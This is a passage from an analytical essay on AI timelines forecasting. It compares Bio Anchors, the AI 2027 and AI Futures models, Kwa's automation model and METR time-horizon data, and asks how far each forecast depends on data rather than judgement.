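Barnett's argument about prices has not held up well. He noted that the price of computation had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, slower than Cotra's 2.5 years, and put an 80% probability on her hardware milestones being too optimistic. A commenter asked whether specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic would make the price of AI computation fall faster than that of computation in general. Hobbhahn, who had shared Barnett's view, withdrew it in 2023 after taking those two effects into account. Alexander, comparing Cotra's forecasts with data from 2020 to 2025, also found her close on price.

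Barnett had a stronger objection to Karnofsky, who had written that even very demanding requirements would probably become affordable this century and that this point did not depend on so many assumptions. Barnett answered that this conclusion follows from the assumed fall in prices. With Cotra's own conservative inputs, developers still fall far short of the evolution estimate by 2100. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, those inputs put the median at 2090. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard and values the method for the limits it sets on timelines.

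### Forecasters' growth inputs

The forecasting tournament that supplied inputs for the Direct Approach can also be used for a replacement test of Bio Anchors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's requirement distribution and replaces her growth inputs with the superforecasters' medians.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
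| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance by 2050 from the model | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 from the model | 78% | 60% |
| Median date from the model | 2050 | about 2090 |

Cotra's 2.5-year figure for spending is an average that includes the later slowdown. The median is about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with their most conservative. Growth in spending makes the largest difference, followed by the fall in prices.

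The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. However, the tournament had asked them about image classification, where Cotra also thought progress would be faster than on transformative tasks. Hadshar tried assuming slower progress than the superforecasters predicted to account for this, and the results changed little.

Changing the growth inputs delays the date by forty years without any change to the requirement, so growth is a major input to Bio Anchors, as it is to the Direct Approach. Changing only the requirement can move the date at least as far. One commenter on the comparison kept Cotra's other inputs, substituted a requirement distribution he found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. Hadshar also notes that with a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' growth rates are compatible with very short timelines.

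Measured growth has already exceeded some of these inputs. By 2023, the best available hardware offered more computation per dollar than the upper end of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. Epoch had also estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, which is faster than the rate in either column of the table.

### Measured growth

The comparison on Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson assumed at 3.6-fold a year and the growth that Epoch observed at 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the observed growth of physical compute alone.) Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude, which agrees with a frontier of 10^23 and a median requirement of 10^35. The waiting time then depends only on the growth rate:

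| Growth in effective compute per year | OOM per year | Years to cover 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's original model) | 0.40 | 30 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for the assumed rate) | 0.56 | 22 |
| 8.3-fold (assumed compute, observed algorithms) | 0.92 | 13 |
| 10.7-fold (both observed) | 1.03 | 12 |

Replacing assumed growth with measured growth shortens the wait from 22 years to 12, with all the biological estimates unchanged. Algorithmic progress accounts for almost all of the change. Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year.

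Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match the 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to 2–3.5 years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative task.

On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains about a third of the error. The other two thirds come from the measurement she adjusted, which was accurate for image classifiers but not for frontier models. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. A forecaster who copied the published figure without adjusting it would still have greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

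The weights also matter less when growth is fast. The median requirements in the reweighting table span almost eight orders of magnitude. Growth would take about 20 years to cover that range at 2.5-fold a year, and less than eight years at 10.7-fold a year.

John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's takeoff model showed that growth and the requirement interact. Alexander cites it as confirmation that the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Crox puts growth at about 2.5-fold in the original model and 12-fold in Epoch's data. His observed rate is close to Alexander's, although their figures look different. Both include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and they differ only on whether physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 or about 4.

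The gap between the assumed rates matters more. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth a year, which matches Crox's figure. She expected spending to rise faster before 2025, so Alexander's higher figure may describe those early years. At 2.5-fold growth, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years from 2020, which gives 2050, almost exactly her published median. At 3.6-fold growth, the same calculation gives 2042, a decade too early. Measured growth therefore probably brings her forecast forward by closer to 18 years than 10.

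In Crox's forecast, measured growth alone brought full automation forward only to late 2034. He got earlier dates by also lowering the requirement. His 2030 figure is the mean across several scenarios, whose dates range from 2026 to 2035.

He based the lower requirement on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a number he described as hard to ground empirically. He then applied Davidson's judgement that going from 1% to 100% takes six more orders of magnitude. If the true share was as low as 1% or as high as 10%, the requirement would change by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or less than a year and a half of growth. The six orders of magnitude are a bigger assumption, and no measurement supports them.

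Past growth rates also don't guarantee future ones. Crox estimates that spending on the largest training runs rises about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train in 2020, so at that rate a run in 2032 would cost nearly $300 billion, about 1% of current US output and close to Cotra's ceiling. Crox therefore built a slowdown into his scenarios from 2025 onwards.

The absence of transformative AI so far moves the date much less than the growth data do. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic gains of threefold a year over six years multiply that by about 700, so the frontier in late 2026 is equivalent to about 10^29.5 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Under the six bell curves, 13% of the probability lies below that point. Removing that 13% yields 0.2 bits of information, raises the median requirement to almost 10^36 FLOP, and delays the median date by about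 a year, to around the start of 2033.

A date near 2030 also matches many forecasters' current views, and Alexander counts this agreement in the model's favour. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* disagrees. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on a problem), which Cotra's model leaves out. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If this is right, the corrected model's date could be reasonable partly by luck.

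### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra shortened her own forecast long before most of the growth data came in. In August 2022 she published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated the implied Bayes factor for arrival by 2036:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

A factor of 3 could easily pass for the strength of two years of evidence. But Cotra says that it covers both what she had observed since 2020 and what she had concluded from further thought. She lists seven reasons for the earlier date, roughly in order of importance:

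1. A lower bar for transformative AI. Automating most of AI research now seemed enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science.
2. Less need for models that learn new skills quickly, which made short horizons more plausible.
3. More weight on simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.
4. The chance that profitable AI would attract more research money and speed up research itself.
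5. Two more years in which deep learning had kept improving with scale.
6. Faster progress than forecasters had expected on some benchmarks.
7. A correction to the amount of computation that a dollar bought in 2020.

The first three change the target or the weights, and the fourth changes the structure of the growth forecast. Only the last three come mainly from observation. Cotra said the fifth increased her confidence only modestly, because her model had already assumed that scaling would work. She was unsure how much the sixth should count.

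The seventh can be converted into years. A newer chip was about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers used their chips about 1.5 times as efficiently as she had assumed. Multiplied together, these differences come to nearly a factor of ten. Her long-run growth rate produces a factor of ten in about two and a half years, so this correction explains roughly a quarter of the ten-year change. Most of the rest came from new judgements about the requirement.

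DeepMind's Chinchilla results pushed the other way. They showed that a model of a given size should train on more data than researchers had thought. Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so more data meant more compute and a later date. Commenters found it odd that discovering a more efficient way to train good models should delay the forecast. One of them explained that a forecaster who instead fixes the prediction error the model must reach, as Barnett and Besiroglu later did, would draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. The data affected both kinds of forecast, but the direction depended on what the modeler held fixed.

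None of the seven reasons is a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether Cotra still assumed 2.5 years. That assumption turned out to be the largest error in her growth forecast, and she said she had spent less time on it than on any other input.

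## Models based on measured AI abilities: does changing the data change the date?

Cotra had to guess the compute requirement from brains and genomes because in 2020 nobody had a good measure of how AI abilities grow. Forecasters now have one, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and reports the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A forecaster can judge what horizon the target AI would need and extend the measured trend to that length.

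The target horizon implies a requirement. If n is the number of times the horizon has to double, and d is the effective compute that each doubling takes, in orders of magnitude:

log10 R = log10 of the frontier + n × d

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, so that each doubling takes 0.375 orders of magnitude of compute (d = 0.375). A target horizon a thousand times today's is ten doublings away, so reaching it would take less than four orders of magnitude more compute than the current frontier, whereas Cotra's distribution covered more than twenty. The forecaster still has to choose the target horizon and decide whether d will stay constant.

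### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timelines model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do a company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its human engineers. The simpler of its two versions started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, about ten doublings away, while Lifland chose ten years, about sixteen doublings.

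Each forecaster gave roughly 40% of his probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings on the second curve take:

months = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The central value of T was 4.5 months, so ten doublings take 29 months. The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, and the curve reaches an infinite horizon at 45 months. The table compares this curve with steady doublings and with doublings that get slower.

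| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 16 doublings | 46 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| The same time | 3.8 years | 6 years | 17 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 6 years | 13.5 years | 297 years |

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This 60-billion-fold cut adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The last column explains this result, because on the superexponential curve the 36 extra doublings take only 15 months in total.

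The model's median did move from its original values of around 2027 or 2028. Fewer than half of the simulations used the superexponential curve, so the median fell among those that did not. In those simulations, the extra doublings would have added more than 13 years if the model had not also assumed that AI speeds up AI research.

So the superexponential half of the model depended very little on how capable AI systems were at the start, but it did depend on how fast they were improving. The curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, T, which is 70 months if T is 7 months and 35 months if T is 3.5. METR had reported both doubling times, the first for 2019 to 2025 and the second for 2024 and 2025 alone. Even this curve therefore doesn't fully fit the strong form of the charge. But the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks matters just as much as T, and Lifland and Jurkovic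 had entered it as a single number with no uncertainty.

### Two curves through the same points

The nanosecond experiment led titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, to examine the model's code and the arguments for its curve. One argument was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A working month is four to five doublings longer than a working day, so the 10% rule implies that the later step takes about 63% as long. Titotal doubted that this intuition applies to AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

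A second reason was that horizons had recently grown faster. Titotal answered that a shift to a faster exponential, or a one-off gain from training AI systems to act as agents, would look the same. A third reason was that companies now released their models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes the public trend look steeper than the true one, so it counts against the curve. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

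Titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The first was the model's superexponential curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later one 8.4% shorter. It reaches an infinite horizon by 2030. The second, whose exponent grows with the square of time, gives a horizon of a few months by then. The two curves fit about equally well, with a Bayes factor close to one, so a forecaster needs reasons outside the data to prefer the first.

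Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several candidate curves to part of the record and compares how well each predicts the rest. Three of its four measures, including METR's time horizons, show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This is evidence against a single steady exponential since 2019. It is weaker evidence for a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, because a one-time jump to a faster exponential would also show up as acceleration.

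### A benchmark the simulation did not use

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the second version of their model, which started from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on the benchmark to predict when AI would match the best human's score. They had to guess the curve's upper limit, and reported that values between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. All of those values are above the target score of 1.5, which a curve with a limit of 1.4 would never have reached.

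In any case, the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Each forecaster entered his own range for the date:

| Source | 80% range for matching the best human on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Replacing every RE-Bench score with a random number would not have changed the program's forecast. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the ranges, and he agreed to make the write-up clearer. His reply is plausible, since evidence can shape an input that someone sets by judgment, but a tester cannot find out how much it did by rerunning the model.

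As a crude backtest, Titotal also ran the model's formula for AI's help with research backwards in time. The formula gave a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the simulation, which implies that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed with titotal about method but made several changes, including a June 2025 revision that gave the 10% figure a range of values. His colleagues had plotted new AI systems on a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" as weak supporting evidence. Lifland compared the graph with actual simulation runs and agreed that it did not represent the model.

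### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a replacement. The new model extrapolates horizons against effective compute instead of the calendar, and works out the growth of effective compute from computing power, staff, experiments and automation. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model's superexponential version. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows:

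| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years came from horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted. Part of the largest item came from fixing a bug, and part from adding diminishing returns to research, which the model's makers had unknowingly left out of the old version. They acknowledged that changes to the modeling had moved their views more than new evidence had. Lifland then moved his own median from late 2030, the model's date for the Automated Coder, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

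The new model kept the old model's most disputed feature as an adjustable parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last if this factor is below one, and more if it is above one. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

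The simpler formula for AI 2027 shows why. Sixteen doublings take 3.1 years if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 13.5 years if each takes 10% more. This choice also changes how much the measurements affect the date. If METR discovered that today's horizon was half as long as it had thought, the forecast would need a seventeenth doubling, which would delay the date by less than a month in the first case and by 21 months in the second.

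The AI Futures Project defends a factor below one on theoretical grounds. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Even if that is right, it is little evidence about the curve's shape between an hour and a year. The AI 2027 write-up had itself noted that the horizon might never become infinite, because METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, and AIs may always fail more often on long tasks than on short ones.

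Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, compared the effects of changing the curve and changing the data. Switching his version of the model from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping exponential growth but using the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 moved the date four years earlier, to 2030. The data affected the date almost as much as the curve did, so the weak form of the charge applies to this model but the strong form does not.

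### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle the difficulty factor. His model of February 2026 drops time horizons altogether and has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. If C is computing power and S is the gain from better algorithms, their product is effective compute, and:

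f = 1 / [1 + (E / CS)^v]

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation rises from there. People do whatever is left. Automated tasks never hold them up, so automating a share f multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − f). Algorithms then improve according to:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. More automation speeds up research, which raises S and therefore f.

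Kwa described his inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, β between 0.3 and 1, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. He spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up.

Those ranges imply a requirement distribution. Reaching 99% automation means multiplying E by 99^(1/v). With Kwa's ranges for v and for today's f, the requirement is 3 to 10 orders of magnitude above the frontier of January 2026. He assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving 5-fold a year, which together make 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. If that pace continued, the wait would be 3 to 9 years, and the middle of both ranges would give late 2031. Kwa's full simulation gives a median of 2032, described as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. The feedback from automation takes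 up most of the mathematics but apparently does little to the median beyond offsetting diminishing returns and slower growth in compute.

In Kwa's tests, β and 1/v mattered most. A β of 0.9 moved the median to 2034, and 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to push the median into 2036. The split of research output between labour and compute made little difference because both were growing so fast. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. The two models share a structure and many borrowed guesses, so some agreement was inevitable. But Kwa got a similar date without the difficulty factor, which shows that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on that parameter.

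Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but judged that this was probably not feasible. AI automated very little research before 2025, and automation is the main effect in the model. This is a good reason to think old data can't check v, but a less convincing one for β. Even when f is close to zero, the second equation predicts how fast algorithms should have improved, given the growth of staff and computing power. Researchers have imprecise records of both, so they could test β, one of the two inputs that matter most.

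### New horizons and a lower bar

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison between data and judgement. METR had revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the revision, gives METR's old estimate as a doubling every 7 months and the new pace as tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

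Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update attributes this judgement to him alone, but Lifland's median moved at least as far as his. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. The change in the measured trend probably accounts for most of both shifts, and it came partly from METR's better set of tasks and partly from newly tested AI systems.

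### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, inferred the requirement in three ways, from horizons, from revenue and from coding uplift. Uplift is the number of times faster that AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of one means no help at all, so they extrapolated uplift minus one:

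months to wait = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These inputs give 21 months, or May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time, using figures the forecasters discussed.

| Input | Months to wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
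| Uplift needed: 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now: 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now: 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The guessed requirement now has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The date depends much more heavily on the present uplift, for which the data are poor and conflicting. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

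For the revenue method, the forecasters related the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the index. This relationship may not last, because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The forecasters then guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they assumed 5- to 7-fold growth.

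### What agreement between the methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the group calculated the dates afterwards. The forecasters said they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though they might have been biased subconsciously. The exception was Lifland, who saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

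This partial blinding rules out the crudest explanation, that the forecasters adjusted each method until it matched, but the methods are still not independent. One person guessed the inputs to all three after years of watching the same AI systems. All three also use the same model of how fast effective compute grows, and differ only in how they set the level needed for an Automated Coder. An error in the growth forecast would therefore shift all three dates in the same direction.

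A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each method has a typical error of two years, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.8. The average of the three is then only as reliable as 1.15 independent methods:

equivalent independent methods = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15

In this example, the shared part of the error is about 1.8 years and the separate part is about 0.9 years. A shared error cancels when two dates are compared, so the three dates would usually fall within a year or two of each other however large the shared part was. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the separate errors are small. This is useful because the choice of target horizon had been one of the weakest inputs, but it is not evidence about the growth forecast.

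Kokotajlo's fourth method compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method doesn't use the group's model of effective compute, so it is more independent than the other three. But its measures include benchmark scores and revenue, which the others also use, and it assumes the scenario's sequence of events was right.

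The forecasters' dates differed much more than the methods' dates did. In August their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They had the same model and nearly the same evidence, so most of the 26-month spread must come from judgement. When a reader remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

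Another reader had asked whether a year of data should make the forecast narrower. AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could widen if the predicted date moved later. Lifland's 80% range did narrow. It ran from mid-2027 to 2085 in his December 2025 forecast, and from June 2027 to October 2070 in his August 2026 forecast. Some of the change may reflect a different definition of what is being forecast, since the August forecast explicitly assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

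### The November revision

Three months later, one new measurement moved the forecasts further than anything before it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone was multiplying the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

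Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%. The forecasters now focused on the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027.

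One of their methods was a formal update, which forward simulations usually lack. They kept the model's existing input distributions, ran the simulations, and discarded every run that did not match the 1.7 estimate. The median date among the remaining runs was February 2027. When they also required an AI contribution of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date became later, because the acceleration then looked less steep than in a typical run that matched only the 1.7 estimate.

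Keeping less than 4% of the runs gives more than 4.6 bits of information about the simulated histories, though it could give less about the arrival date alone. In Bio Anchors, the fact that transformative AI has not arrived yet gave about 0.2 bits. New data can change the date in this model.

It is less clear whether the result should have changed the date so much. The model had given it less than a 4% chance, so either an unlikely combination of inputs was correct or the model itself is wrong. Discarding the runs that didn't match the result allows only for the first possibility. If a rival model had given the result a 20% chance, the result would multiply the odds favoring that model over this one by more than five. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between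 July 2027 and mid-2028.

The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were exact. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI is again responsible for 80% of the acceleration, a figure of 1.4 implies an AI contribution of only 1.3. Outsiders cannot redo the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

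Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. In one model of AI research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would alone speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

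Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-fold speedup would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher would give up only about 40% of headcount to keep the newest models instead of an older one. That answer implies a speedup of about 1.3 times for labour and only 1.10 to 1.12 times overall.

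Other forecasters shortened their timelines at about the same time, but much of that agreement comes from the same report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on her draft. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people who were updating should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own pace. Anyone who had believed those descriptions would have learned less from METR's findings in November.

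## How modelers answer the charge of restating their assumptions

Most modelers admit that they set many inputs by judgement. They answer that such a forecast can still be useful, but they disagree about what it is useful for. One proposed use is to limit the range of plausible dates, and another is to expose mistaken inputs so that others can correct them.

### Bounding a date without pinpointing it

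Karnofsky agrees that Bio Anchors can't pinpoint when transformative AI will arrive, but values it for bounding the date. He contrasts it with a climate model, which includes a best guess about every major influence on temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out influences that he considers almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of assembling training data. It also assumes that developers will train one enormous model on the hardest tasks by trial and error, which he thinks is unlikely.

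If brute-force training would work, then by the time developers can afford it, somebody has probably built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. The year in which brute force becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound on the year of arrival, even if nobody uses it. Karnofsky made a rough allowance for everything the model omits, then listed the probabilities he could sympathise with. The last column gives the output of Bio Anchors as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* interprets it.

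| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with | Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | over 50% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% | 80% |

To challenge a claim that a probability lies within certain limits, a tester has to find defensible inputs that push it outside them. A large shift in the median is not enough. With the superforecasters' slower growth forecast, the model gives a probability of 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 28% by 2060, which is barely inside Karnofsky's range. The superforecasters' most conservative inputs put the median after 2100 and would probably give a 2060 figure outside that range. The late limit therefore depends on the growth forecast, as Barnett objected.

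If effective compute grows at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, the six bell curves with Cotra's weights give about a 70% chance that developers can afford the compute required for transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky had little sympathy for any probability above 50% for transformative AI by that date. His limit could still hold if problems with data and training environments had a 30% chance of delaying it past 2036. But the model doesn't cover those problems, so support for the limit would have to come from outside it. A workable route to transformative AI can set only a latest date, since somebody may find one that needs less compute.

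A shortage of training data could also undermine the latest date. A commenter on Karnofsky's later defence of the method pointed out that GPT-3 learned from text people had already written, and that no similar supply may exist for transformative tasks. Another replied that developers can buy data. A company spending $10 billion on a training run could, for a tenth of that, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce it. The latest date holds only if money and a few decades are enough to solve the problem.

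### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that biology supplies even a bound. He argued that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the computing power available but almost no information about how much would be needed at each level of knowledge.

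He illustrated the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew the law was exactly true couldn't use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum. He thought biology couldn't supply the missing number for AI forecasts, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently. He considered comparing their operations no better than comparing their power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

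This complaint is more serious than the complaint that the requirement distribution is too narrow. If the biological estimates carry no information, Cotra had no reason to centre the distribution where she did, and the centre affects the date far more than the width does.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue, in which an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation is at least a soft upper bound. He answers that the architecture might not produce human-level intelligence at any scale, and that he suspected a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His opponent objects that this is inconsistent with calling Cotra's dates predictably too late, which makes sense only if her route, or something close to it, would work. He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and says that the method by itself gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive, and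 that his view that her dates are too late is separate.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky said he didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to be enough, but thought something not far from it probably would be, with decades of further innovation. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions.

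Evidence since then favours Karnofsky on whether the route works. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened. But he credits Yudkowsky's reasoning that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Today's systems use training methods that GPT-3 lacked, so they don't test Yudkowsky's guess about the exact architecture, but they do support the looser claim that the bound depends on.

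Yudkowsky also made the charge directly, suggesting that "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let Cotra's model produce the number that sounds reasonable. Her median was exactly thirty years away, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that people he knew had read the same report and settled on fifteen years or less.

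That answer shows that the report doesn't force anyone to forecast a date thirty years away, but it also suggests that much of the result depends on readers' own judgement. The growth data provide a better answer. Replacing assumed growth with measured growth moves the median to the early 2030s with every biological estimate unchanged, which would not happen if the model could only give a date thirty years away.

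### Working out what the assumptions imply

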